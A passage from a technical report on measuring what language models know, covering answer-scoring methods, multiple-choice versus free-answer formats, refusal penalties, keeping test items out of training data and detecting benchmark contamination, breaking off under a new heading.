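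BERT lost most of its accuracy on capitals when the sentence pattern changed, but the same change made no difference to the Llama 2 models. Wiland and colleagues suspect that BERT's training data, mainly Wikipedia, contained too few styles of writing. They average each model's score over three patterns per relation.

Of the 22 models in the 2024 paper, Llama-2-13B scored highest at 66.9%, compared with 4.7% for guessing. Mistral-7B scored 65.4%, while the older OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 47.9%. The larger BERT scored 19.9% and the smallest GPT-2 13.5%. All these models are several generations old, so the figures are mainly useful as a historical baseline.

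BEAR originally gave only an overall score, but Ploner and colleagues have since labelled each relation with up to three subject areas. They also compared ranking with LAMA's method of filling in a blank, by training BERT further on scientific abstracts and testing it on LAMA's Wikidata facts after each stage. The model seemed to forget far more when it filled in a blank than when it ranked a fixed list of answers. For example, it now completed "The native language of Marie Curie is" with "considered", "discussed" and "presented". Its predictions had shifted towards the style of scientific prose, and this shift was scored as lost knowledge in the blank-filling test.

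### Options that are likely in any context

A statement's log-likelihood depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is true. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. The model assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but assigns "U.S. of A." a lower one. It divides the probability of the right answer among all the ways of writing it, and the score includes only one of them.

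Their correction subtracts the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:", from its log-probability after the question:

score = log P(option | question) − log P(option | neutral prompt)

Suppose a model scores "United States" at −1.5 and "South Africa" at −2.0 after "Nelson Mandela was the first black president of". It gets the item wrong because "United States" scores higher. If the two names score −2.5 and −5.0 after just "was the president of", subtracting those scores gives 1.0 for "United States" and 3.0 for "South Africa", so the correct answer now ranks first.

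Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes. It gave the best or joint best result on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's score from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC. On HellaSwag, averaging over tokens worked far better than either the plain sum or the correction.

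Their explanation, competition between wordings, has weaker support than the correction itself. To test it, they reversed the questions in COPA, a set about causes and effects, so that the model scored the same sentence after different openings. This removed the competition between wordings, so plain probabilities should have done better than on the original questions. They did better for only four of the eight models, and worse for three. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) also identifies cases in which competition cannot matter. If the top two options have probabilities of 50% and 30%, and all unlisted text has 15%, giving that 15% to the runner-up would raise it to only 45%. The correction may help mainly because it offsets a general preference for common phrases.

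Other testers divide the sum by the number of characters in the option. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the plain sum, the averages per token and per character, and a version of Holtzman's correction on ten benchmarks. They recommend the average per character for five of them, the correction for three whose answers contain unusual phrases, and the plain sum for the other two. The options in those benchmarks are mostly phrases or sentences. BEAR's options are names, like most of Doge's, so BEAR's finding in favour of the sum is probably the better guide for tests of that kind.

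### Credit for nearly right answers

Ranking the options also shows how close a model came when it was wrong. The mean rank (MR) and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) reflect this, while Hits@1 counts only first places. A model that guesses among ten options puts the correct answer at each rank with probability 1/10. Its Hits@1 is therefore .10, and the other two chance values are:

- MR = (1 + 2 + … + 10)/10 = 5.5
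- MRR = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10)/10 ≈ 2.929/10 ≈ .293

In Doge's Health & Medicine category, Kocijan and colleagues report a Hits@1 of .27 for both TuckER and ConvE, or about 40 of the 150 items. ConvE has the better mean rank (3.43 against 3.95) and MRR (.493 against .461). On the items where the correct answer did not rank first, TuckER's mean rank is (3.95 − .27)/.73, or about 5.0, and ConvE's is about 4.3. Random placement in positions two to ten would give 6. Both models therefore had some knowledge of the facts they got wrong, and ConvE seems to have had more, although a difference of half a place in overall mean rank is modest on 150 items.

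Mean rank (MR) and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) can order two models differently. A model that ranks the correct answer first on one item and ninth on another has an MR of 5 and an MRR of .56. A model that ranks it third both times has a better MR, 3, but a worse MRR, .33. MRR gives most of its weight to the top places, since moving from second to first adds .5 to an item's score and moving from tenth to ninth adds about .01. MR is more informative for a model that often ranks the correct answer near the top but not first.

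Developers who track a language model through pre-training can use the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tested 26 models with two billion parameters at 11 points in training. They looked for measures that rose steadily, differed clearly from chance and ranked the models consistently from one point to the next. The probability of the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy did better in 6%. In three larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy misses gradual learning because it does not change until the correct answer becomes more probable than every wrong one. However, the probability of the correct answer ignores the wrong options, so it could rise because a model has learned how answers are usually phrased.

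### Completing a sentence or choosing a letter

In these methods, which researchers call completion or cloze scoring, the model never sees the options side by side. The alternative is to list the options beside letters in the prompt, as in a multiple-choice exam, and take the model's most probable letter as its answer. This format lets the model compare the options and handle one such as "none of the above", which makes no sense on its own.

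Small and partly trained models often cannot answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Gu and colleagues followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on MMLU and found that its completion scores were informative from early on, but its letter scores stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. After that, the letter format gave higher scores. On the harder part of ARC, the eight weakest of 15 models were near chance with letters but above it with completion. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with completion. A developer who used letters too early would therefore see apparent gaps in every category, and using completion on a strong model would underestimate its knowledge.

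Under OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues propose, evaluators run both formats and keep the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule for the next generation of OLMo models. The rule suits comparisons between models of very different strength, but a diagnostic test should use one format for all its categories. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the formats across 22 models and reports that the better one depends on the task. Applying the OLMES rule to each category separately could therefore produce a history score from the completion format and a science score from the letter format, and the difference between them would be a poor measure of knowledge.

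The choice of format can reverse a conclusion. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions before and after compressing its weights to four bits each. Its accuracy rose by 9.8 points when they averaged the log-probabilities of each option, but by a statistically insignificant 0.8 points when they added them. When they scored the option letters instead, accuracy fell by 13.6 points.

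Such reversals can affect what developers do next. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training text. The model trained on a web corpus called MADLAD-400 came first under a scoring setup that used completion and accuracy, but last under one that used letters and the probability of the right answer. The setups also combined task scores differently, so the format was only part of the cause.

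Many commercial interfaces do not provide the token probabilities needed for completion scoring. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) therefore ranks options by log-likelihood for open models but has closed models write their answers. *Global PIQA* (2025) scores base models by completion and asks models trained to follow instructions for a written answer. In both cases, score differences between the two groups of models may come partly from the scoring method.

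### The order of the options

The order of the options can affect the result when a model answers with a letter, but not in completion scoring, which handles each option separately. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at A, then at B, C and D, and compared the four scores. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst position. The models answered directly in the first two columns of figures and were prompted to think step by step in the third.

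| Model | No examples | Five examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less sensitive to order. The smallest model was the most sensitive, but the trend among the others is uneven. When answering directly, DeepSeek-V4 had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B, which has about 1/200 as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. Order mattered more in languages other than English. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

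A model's preference for one answer position can look like a difference in knowledge between categories. If A is correct for 40% of the history items but 10% of the science items, a model that favours A will seem better at history. Builders can avoid this by placing the correct answer in each position equally often within every category. They can also rotate the options and average the scores, but a ten-option item then takes ten runs. Even after averaging over all rotations, Abbas and colleagues found large disagreements between the letter and completion formats.

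### Multiple choice or free answers

Most new knowledge tests for frontier models since 2024, including SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and AA-Omniscience, ask for a short answer in the model's own words. This all but eliminates lucky guesses. In multiple choice, testers can only estimate their effect. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among n options on the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/n. Solving for k gives

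k = (a − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n)

Correcting for guessing lowers 5★E's score in Doge's Geography category from .57 to .52. On a four-option test, the same .57 would fall to .43. The correction is too small for a model that can rule out some of the options, because its guesses succeed more often than random ones. It also doesn't adjust for recognising an answer being easier than producing one.

Chandak and colleagues recommend giving models the question without its options and having a second model compare the response with a reference answer. They found that this method agreed with human graders better than multiple choice did, and that it significantly changed the rankings of several models. A grading model without a reference answer also agreed poorly with human graders.

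Some multiple-choice questions have too many correct answers once the options are removed. An item may ask which of ten people was a painter, for example, but thousands of people were painters. Doge's builders checked only that one of the ten options was right, so someone would have to reread all 1,800 items to convert the test to free answers. Free answers also work poorly for small models, because a model that can produce almost nothing will score near zero in every category.

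The main argument for multiple choice is that a program can mark it without error, as long as the key is right. Free answers need judgement, so for AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues use a Gemini model to sort responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. They chose this model because it agreed with human grading better than three others did.

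Even a good grader can distort a comparison if it makes more mistakes in one category than in another. Abbas and colleagues give a formula for measurements of this kind:

m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Here π is the true share of correct answers, s is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, c is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and m is the resulting score. Suppose a model answers 30% of the questions correctly in each of two categories, and the grader rejects 97% of wrong answers in both. If it accepts 95% of correct answers in the first category, the score is 30.6%. If it accepts only 80% in the second, perhaps because foreign names there have several spellings, the score is 26.1%. To catch such differences in the grader's accuracy, builders need to check a sample of its decisions in every category.

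### Refusals and penalties for wrong answers

A model that writes its own answers can also decline to answer. Accuracy treats "I don't know" and a false answer alike, so a model can only gain by guessing. Jackson and colleagues instead rank models by the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100:

OI = 100(c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

In this formula, c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined.

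Suppose two models can each answer 300 of 1,000 questions correctly without guessing. One guesses on the remaining 700 and gets 50 right, while the other declines to answer them. A third model declines all 1,000. The table also gives the F1 score that SimpleQA uses.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Accuracy | F1 | Omniscience Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 350 | 650 | 0 | 35% | 35 | −30 |
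| Declines when unsure | 300 | 0 | 700 | 30% | 46 | 30 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The index puts the guessing model below one that never answers. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, oddly, a model declining every question would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. Under the index, an answer with probability q of being right scores q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above one half. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but it does not state the one-half threshold.

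The index is useful for choosing a model whose answers people will rely on. It is less suitable for finding gaps in a training corpus, because the score depends on both the model's knowledge and how well the model judges that knowledge. A model might decline more medical questions than sports questions because its developers trained it to be careful about health, and its medical score would then understate what it had learned. To measure knowledge alone, a developer can tell the model to give its best guess every time and count the correct answers. Some models will still decline some questions, so the results should include the number of refusals in each category.

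## Keeping the test apart from the training data

A reasoning test can use problems that a model has never seen, but a knowledge test cannot do the same with facts, because a model can know a fact only if its training text stated that fact or other facts that imply it. For example, FACTS Parametric, Google's test of what models know without search, asks who played the harmonica on the theme song of the television series *The Rockford Files*. A model could not work out the answer, Tommy Morgan, by reasoning alone. Test builders therefore try to keep the questions out of the training data but accept that the facts will be there.

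### Four kinds of exposure

A model could meet the fact about Tommy Morgan during training in four ways.

| What the training text contains | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fact in other words | An obituary that mentions Morgan's harmonica on the theme | Legitimate |
| The source article | Wikipedia's article on Morgan | Legitimate, unless the item copies its wording |
| A paraphrase of the item | A reworded copy of the test question, with the answer | Inflates the score |
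| The exact item with its answer | The test's own public file | Inflates the score |

All four teach the model the same fact, but two of them are a problem because a category score is an estimate. The 150 items in a Doge category stand for thousands of facts that nobody tested. Obituaries and encyclopedia articles cover tested and untested facts alike, so a model that learns from them improves on both, whereas a leaked test file covers only the tested ones. If a model can recall 40% of the facts in a category and then memorises half of the items from a leaked copy, it will score 70% (.5 + .5 × .4), although it can still recall only about 40% of the facts on the subject.

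It does little harm if the training data happens to include an ordinary quiz site with a test question on it, but a developer who adds articles because the test uses them as sources distorts the score.

Reusing a source article's wording can also inflate a score. Doge's items mostly keep the words of the Britannica article, so a model that has memorised the original sentence could complete the item without being able to use the fact in any other form.

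Paraphrased items are harder to keep out than exact copies. Developers usually look for test items in their corpus by matching strings of words, so they miss items that have been reworded or translated. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) cites earlier work in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on benchmarks that had leaked past the usual filters in this way.

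Implied facts are even harder to trace because, as Kocijan and colleagues point out, it is difficult to tell whether a pre-trained model learned a general fact directly or inferred it from many specific ones. They could test the opposite step, from a general fact to a new case, because they wrote the new cases themselves. In their example, a model learns in extra training that Mary visited Broadway and must then infer that she visited Manhattan. For 100 such items, they also tested the background fact alone (here, that Broadway is in Manhattan), and the conclusion without the extra fact, as a baseline for guessing. The KBC models could not combine the two facts, so they probably needed to be trained on a fact more or less directly. Large language models can infer more, such as a person's native language from a name, so they might still answer an item correctly even if every sentence stating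 the fact were deleted from their training data.

### Avoiding Wikipedia or requiring it

Doge's builders avoided English Wikipedia to limit overlap with training corpora and other datasets. Such overlap is easy to miss. Kocijan and colleagues wanted to compare their models with one that started from vectors trained on Wikidata, but they left this comparison out for two standard benchmarks, FB15K237 and WN18RR, which come from the databases Freebase and WordNet. Some of Wikidata's facts came from Freebase, and Wikidata has links to WordNet, so the vectors might already have contained the answers.

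In more than 99% of the test triples in ReVerb20K and ReVerb45K, at least one name or relation phrase did not appear in OLPBENCH. But the comparison was of the text itself, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, so "NBC" and "NBC Television" would count as different names. The high figure shows that the models were tested on new wording, but many of the facts may have appeared in OLPBENCH in other words.

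Cheng and colleagues chose the opposite policy for FACTS Parametric, requiring every answer to be in Wikipedia. They wanted to test facts that a model had probably had the chance to learn, and they assume that all large language models train on Wikipedia. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) partly supports this assumption, describing Wikipedia as the most common encyclopedia in pre-training corpora. It also lists a corpus from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, so a Chinese version of Doge would need to avoid both encyclopedias.

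To apply the Wikipedia rule, the Google team had Gemini 2.5 Pro use a search tool to propose an answer to each candidate question, and kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer. The team then removed the questions that open models could answer, and three human annotators checked each remaining question against the wider web. The annotators also had to find a Wikipedia page that stated the fact, and the team dropped the question if they found none. Annotators could correct a faulty question or answer if this did not change what the user wanted to know, and another annotator then checked the correction.

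Half of the 2,104 questions are public and half are private. The table gives results on both halves together from December 2025.

| Model | Correct | Declined to answer | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 63.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 29.9% | 47.4% |
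| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

The best model missed almost a quarter of these facts, although Wikipedia states them all. The team deliberately kept questions that other models could not answer, so this error rate does not measure how much of Wikipedia the model had failed to learn.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also grades the answers. Adding o3 and Grok 4 as graders did not change the ranking of the models. A bias in the selection of questions would be harder to detect. Annotators saw only the questions for which Gemini's search had found a supporting Wikipedia page, so the remaining questions may suit Gemini models slightly better than other models.

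Scores under the two policies mean different things. A wrong answer on FACTS Parametric suggests that the model failed to retain or recall something it had probably read. A correct answer on Doge meant that a KBC model had learned a fact from Wikipedia's wording and could recognise it in Britannica's. A wrong answer on Doge could mean that the corpus lacked the fact, which is useful to know when assembling a corpus. FACTS Parametric is less useful for this purpose because it excludes the facts most likely to be missing.

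The Wikipedia rule also does not guarantee that a fact was in a model's training data. FACTS Parametric uses only facts that do not change or that the question ties to a date, but an editor may add an old fact to an article after a model's training cutoff. Test builders could check the article's edit history and use only statements added before the training cutoff of the oldest model they plan to test.

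A developer could also use both policies in one test. Each category would have some facts that Wikipedia states and some that it omits, with subjects of similar popularity. A model that did well only on the facts Wikipedia states probably got most of its knowledge of that category from Wikipedia. The omitted facts should concern subjects that have a Wikipedia article, because the developer needs page views to match the subjects by popularity.

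### Britannica in web-scale training data

Doge's models learned their facts only from OLPBENCH, so Britannica was a separate source for them. Large language models train on text from much of the web, a good deal of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4, a widely used corpus, is a filtered version of a single Common Crawl scrape from April 2019 (*Paloma*, 2023) and covers 15.7 million websites (Search Engine Land, *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google’s C4 dataset*).

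Published breakdowns of C4 concentrate on its largest sites. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) names patent databases, open-access publishers, the document-sharing site Scribd and an investment advice site. Even the largest, Google's patent site, accounts for less than 0.05% of the corpus, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). Thousands of encyclopedia articles could go unnoticed in a corpus spread over so many sites, so the breakdowns don't show whether C4 contains Britannica.

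The *Washington Post* has published a tool for looking up individual sites in C4, but finding Britannica there would not show which of its articles C4 includes. C4's filters remove pages that contain words on a list of profanities, which could affect articles on sexual health more than articles on baseball. Later corpora had more chances to include any given article. The English part of mC4, a successor to C4, draws on 71 Common Crawl scrapes, and Falcon RefinedWeb samples all Common Crawl scrapes up to June 2023.

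Britannica has sued three AI companies for copying its articles. It filed the first suit, against the search company Perplexity, in New York on 10 September 2025. The passages on copying in Susman Godfrey's *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) concern a program that collects web pages for Perplexity's system to look up when it answers a question, so they reveal little about pre-training. Perplexity has asked the court to dismiss some of the claims, and the court has given the two sides until 15 March 2027 to gather evidence, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI copyright cases.

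Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued OpenAI on 13 March 2026, and that suit is also about training. They accuse the company of copying nearly 100,000 online articles to train ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that its models train on publicly available data and that this is fair use, but it did not deny that the data included Britannica. On 21 April, the judge paused the case until the court decides the summary judgment motions in other suits against OpenAI, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026). Publishers were still waiting for that decision on 2 November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

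Britannica sued Anthropic in Delaware on 4 December 2026. *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026), a news page from the writing-software company Entangled Text, reports that the complaint cites near-verbatim output from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Britannica wants the court to order the destruction of any Claude models and training sets built with its articles.

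None of the three cases has yet established what any model trained on. Near-verbatim output would be strong evidence of training if the model produced it without search, but a model with search could have copied a page it had just retrieved. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found Britannica among the 25 most cited sites in a sample of answers from AI search engines, with 156 citations against 1,189 for English Wikipedia. Testers therefore need to make sure search is off before they treat a familiar sentence as memorised.

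It is safest to assume that a large model of 2026 was trained on at least some of Britannica's articles. This would not contaminate Doge, since training on source articles is legitimate, but a high score would no longer show that the model can transfer knowledge from one encyclopedia to another. A greater concern is that Kocijan and colleagues released Doge's code and data publicly, so a web crawler could have collected the questions and answers.

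The amount of Britannica in the training data may also change from one model to the next. The lawsuits could lead developers to license the articles or remove them, and publishers can restrict AI crawlers, as the publishers of the sources for some original SimpleQA questions do. Differences in Doge scores between models could then reflect access to Britannica rather than general knowledge.

### Private questions, encrypted files and canary strings

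The simplest protection is to keep the questions private. Half of FACTS Parametric is private, and Kaggle, a data science platform that Google owns, runs every model on both halves. Other developers can read the public half to see what the questions are like, but they cannot accidentally train on the private half.

Testing a closed model exposes the private questions, because Kaggle has to send them to the company that runs it. The company could record them and find the answers with a search engine. Competitors must also trust Google to keep the private half away from the people who train Gemini. There is no sign that either problem has occurred, but outsiders cannot check. A lower score on the private half would be a warning, but Cheng and colleagues report only the average of the two halves. With 1,052 questions in each half and an accuracy near 50%, a gap of less than about 4 percentage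 points could be due to chance.

Developers learn a lot from reading the questions that a model got wrong, which they can't do if the whole test is private. Test builders can instead publish part of every category and keep the rest private for scoring. If they divided Doge's 150 items per category equally, the private score would be based on 75 items, with a margin of error of about 11 points instead of 8.

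Builders who want to publish a whole test set can at least make it less likely to be copied into training data by accident, for example by encrypting the file and publishing the key with it. Anyone can then decrypt the questions and run the test, but an ordinary crawler collects only encrypted text. The protection fails once somebody posts the readable questions elsewhere, perhaps in a code repository or a discussion of a model's mistakes.

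Another method is to put a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that should not appear anywhere else, in every file of the test. Developers can search their corpus for the string and delete any document that contains it, but this depends on their choosing to look. Testers can also give a finished model the first part of the string and see whether it produces the rest. If it does, the string was in the training data, although it may have come from an article about the test. If it does not, the test may still have leaked, because a model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data, and people who copy a question rarely copy the string with it.

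### New facts and new questions

A test that uses only facts from after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, can measure search but not parametric knowledge. The model cannot have seen the questions, but it cannot have learned the answers either. Cheng and colleagues decided against using only such facts even for FACTS Search, their separate test of web search, because models have different cutoffs and it is hard to guarantee that a fact is new to all of them. They instead used questions about obscure subjects and questions that combine several facts.

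Recent facts can still help check a knowledge test. A model should score about 10% on ten-option items about events after its training cutoff. If it scores 25% on a large set of such items, the likely explanations are that the options contain clues, the events were predictable, or the training text is more recent than the developer says.

Builders usually get more from writing new questions about old facts. A question about Tommy Morgan written in December 2026 cannot have been in the training data of a model completed in November, but the fact it tests can. The model's release date is a safer guide than its stated cutoff, because developers often train a model on newer material after pre-training. The protection is temporary, since developers may train the next model on the new questions.

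### Rewriting and replacing items

MMLU-CF (the "CF" stands for "contamination-free") is a 2024 alternative to MMLU. Its builders collected questions from the web, reworded them, shuffled the answer options and replaced some options with "None of the other choices". They published one part of the set and kept the other private.

Rewriting works well against a model that has memorised the letter of the correct option, but less well against one that has learned the answer itself from a leaked item. The 13-billion-parameter model that Roig mentions learned from disguised copies and did well on the originals, so a model that learned from the originals could probably do well on disguised copies too.

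A lower score on rewritten items is only weak evidence that the originals leaked, because some changes make the questions harder. For example, choosing "None of the other choices" requires ruling out every other option. That option also makes completion scoring impossible, so builders of a diagnostic set for small models would do better to reword the question and leave the options as names.

Roig objects that rewriting repairs contamination only after it has happened, and proposes generating a fresh test for every run. Roig's method, RIKER, fills a database with invented details, such as the landlords, tenants and rents in a set of leases. A program then writes the documents from templates and derives the questions and answers from the database. Changing the random seed produces new documents and questions with the same structure. The model can answer the questions because it receives the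 documents with them. The method would not work for parametric knowledge, because a model cannot have learned about leases that were invented after its training.

A knowledge test has to use real facts, and varying the wrong answers does not stop a model from using a leaked correct answer. With a pool of 30 suitable wrong answers, a program could create more than 14 million different sets of nine for Doge's Mandela item. A model that had memorised "South Africa" from a leaked copy would answer correctly whichever set it was given.

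Builders therefore need to replace the facts themselves from time to time. Replacing a third of a set the size of Doge each year would take 600 new facts, or 50 per category. The new facts should follow the same rules as the old ones for subcategories, popularity and answer types. Even then, they may not be as hard. When Doge grew from 600 general-knowledge items to 1,800, the best model changed from ConvE to 5★E.

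An older model can help measure the change in difficulty, because its weights stay the same. If it scores 55% on the 600 retired items and 45% on the 600 new ones, the new items are about ten points harder for it, and a similar drop in a newer model's score may not be due to contamination. The older model must predate both sets, or leaked items could have raised its score on the retired ones.

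## Detecting exposure and estimating its effect

Private questions and fresh facts reduce contamination, but developers still need to check whether a model was trained on the test items and how much this raised its scores. Anyone who can search the training corpus can check for exposure fairly directly, but outsiders testing a closed model have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

### Searching the corpus

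The standard method is to search for long word sequences that appear in both an item and the corpus. For example, an item might read "Which musician played the harmonica on the theme song of the television series The Rockford Files?"

1. Put the question in lower case and remove the punctuation, which leaves 16 words.
2. List every sequence of 13 consecutive words. There are four, starting at "which", "musician", "played" and "the harmonica".
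3. Search the corpus, cleaned in the same way, for each sequence.
4. Flag the item if any of the four turns up.

A page with an exact copy of the question contains all four sequences. A page with the words "Name the harmonica player on the Rockford Files theme" shares at most three consecutive words with the item, so the search misses it. The search would even miss a copy with only "television" changed to "TV", because all four sequences include that word.

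OpenAI used this method in its 2020 audit of GPT-3. The company had tried to remove test items from the corpus before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. It flagged every item that shared a 13-word sequence with the corpus (or the whole item, if it was shorter) and scored the remaining "clean" items separately. The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but GPT-3 usually scored nearly the same on the clean items as on the full set. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the search flagged 29% of items, and GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean ones. In three reading tests it flagged over 90%, but for the matches the team inspected, the corpus contained the source passages and not the questions. Counting shared wording can therefore greatly overstate contamination in tests built from public articles.

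Developers can find paraphrases and some translations of test items by using an embedding model to retrieve the passages closest in meaning to each item. However, embedding trillions of words takes a lot of compute. The search also retrieves ordinary statements of the fact, such as an obituary that mentions Tommy Morgan's harmonica, so a person or another model has to separate these from copies of the question.

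Outsiders can search open corpora with an index such as infini-gram, released in 2024. It stores a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches. Even in a corpus of five trillion tokens, this takes only about 43 halvings. The phrase can be any length, so the user doesn't have to settle on 13 words in advance.

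Short facts are hard to check with any of these tools. "The capital city of Uganda is called Kampala" has eight words, too few for a 13-word match. Matching the whole sentence instead would flag travel guides and school pages that state the fact legitimately. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, had this problem when preparing a corpus for experiments with inserted test items. They removed documents that already contained the items, but if an item was short enough to match many documents by chance, they dropped the item instead.

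The text around a fact is often better evidence of a leak than the fact itself. A document is probably a copy of the test if it lists the nine wrong answers to Doge's Mandela item in their published order, or if it contains Doge's items on Mandela, baseball and chemistry together.

### Inferring exposure from a model's behaviour

Testers who lack access to the training corpus can give a model the opening words of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest. This works only if the model has strongly memorised the text. It also works poorly for facts, because any capable model will continue "Nelson Mandela, first black president of" with "South Africa", whether or not it has seen the item. If the model went on to list the item's wrong answers, Nazi Germany and the United Nations, that would be stronger evidence of exposure.

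Another method compares a model's results on the original items and on reworded ones. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, tested seven recent models this way on nine multilingual test sets, using nine rewordings of each item by a Qwen model. They found a statistically significant gap between original and reworded items in 67.9% of model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of recognising paraphrases, but in only 1.7% for Global MMLU. At their threshold, about 5% of pairs should show a gap by chance, so the Global MMLU result is no evidence of exposure.

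Detection methods can disagree widely. Earlier studies flagged all seven models they checked on the translation test FLORES, while Uppadhyay and colleagues found a gap in 1.2% of cases. They also tried a quiz in which a model picks the original item from among versions with synonyms swapped in. Changing only the name of the test set in the prompt changed recognition of the same 100 items by 1 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model.

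Membership tests use a model's token probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data. The simplest test averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens. Min-K% averages only the lowest ones, assuming that an unfamiliar text is more likely than a memorised one to contain a few very improbable words. Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's score for how predictable its position was.

Wei and colleagues could measure the accuracy of these tests because they had inserted randomly chosen MMLU items into the training data of their Hubble models. The table gives the probability that a test rates an inserted item as more familiar than one they left out, for a model with eight billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. A probability of .50 is chance level.

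| Copies inserted | Average log-probability | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .53 | .58 |
| 4 | .63 | .73 |
| 16 | .86 | .94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | .99 |

The tests are close to useless when an item was inserted once and nearly perfect when it was inserted 64 times. They would probably do worse in an audit of a real knowledge test. Random insertion made the inserted and uninserted items alike, but in a real test, items about famous facts can look leaked even when they aren't. A membership test could therefore flag more items in geography than in medicine just because the geography facts are better known.

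### Testing for the published order

Test sets usually circulate as files with the items in a fixed order. A model that has memorised parts of such a file will assign a higher probability to the published order than to others, and there is no reason to expect this of a model that has never seen the file. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

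1. Divide the file into r groups of neighbouring items, for example 50.
2. Compute the model's log-likelihood for each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the items within the group many times and average the log-likelihoods of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first: sᵢ = log p(group i as published) − mean log p(group i shuffled).
5. Test whether the average of these differences, s̄, is above zero: t = s̄/(d/√r), where d is their standard deviation.

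If the differences across 50 groups average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 4, t is about 2.1. A model not trained on the file would produce a value that high about 2% of the time.

The main assumption is that every order of the items was equally likely to be published. A file sorted by subject or containing numbered questions breaks this assumption. The calculation also treats the items as independent. It needs token probabilities, so it can't be used on many commercial models.

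Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a corpus containing ten test sets, each included between 1 and 100 times. Their test detected every set with ten or more copies, with p-values below one in ten billion, but none of the three with a single copy. In a further experiment, the detection threshold was around four copies.

Oren and colleagues also applied the test to real models. For MMLU, they left out 14 of the 57 subject files because the test had flagged them for a model trained only on biomedical papers or for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Neither model could have been trained on these files, so the order of their questions was probably not arbitrary. Combining the other 43 files gave p-values of .014 for Llama 2 7B and .011 for Mistral 7B. They regard this as a sign of mild contamination but not proof, because they chose the files by a rule of thumb.

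The order test gives one result for a whole file and does not identify which items leaked. It also misses items that spread one at a time. A set like Doge could have a separate file for each category, but 150 items is far fewer than the 500 to 1,500 in the experiments. Builders can allow for this test by shuffling the items once before publishing them and stating that they did so.

### How much exposure raises a score

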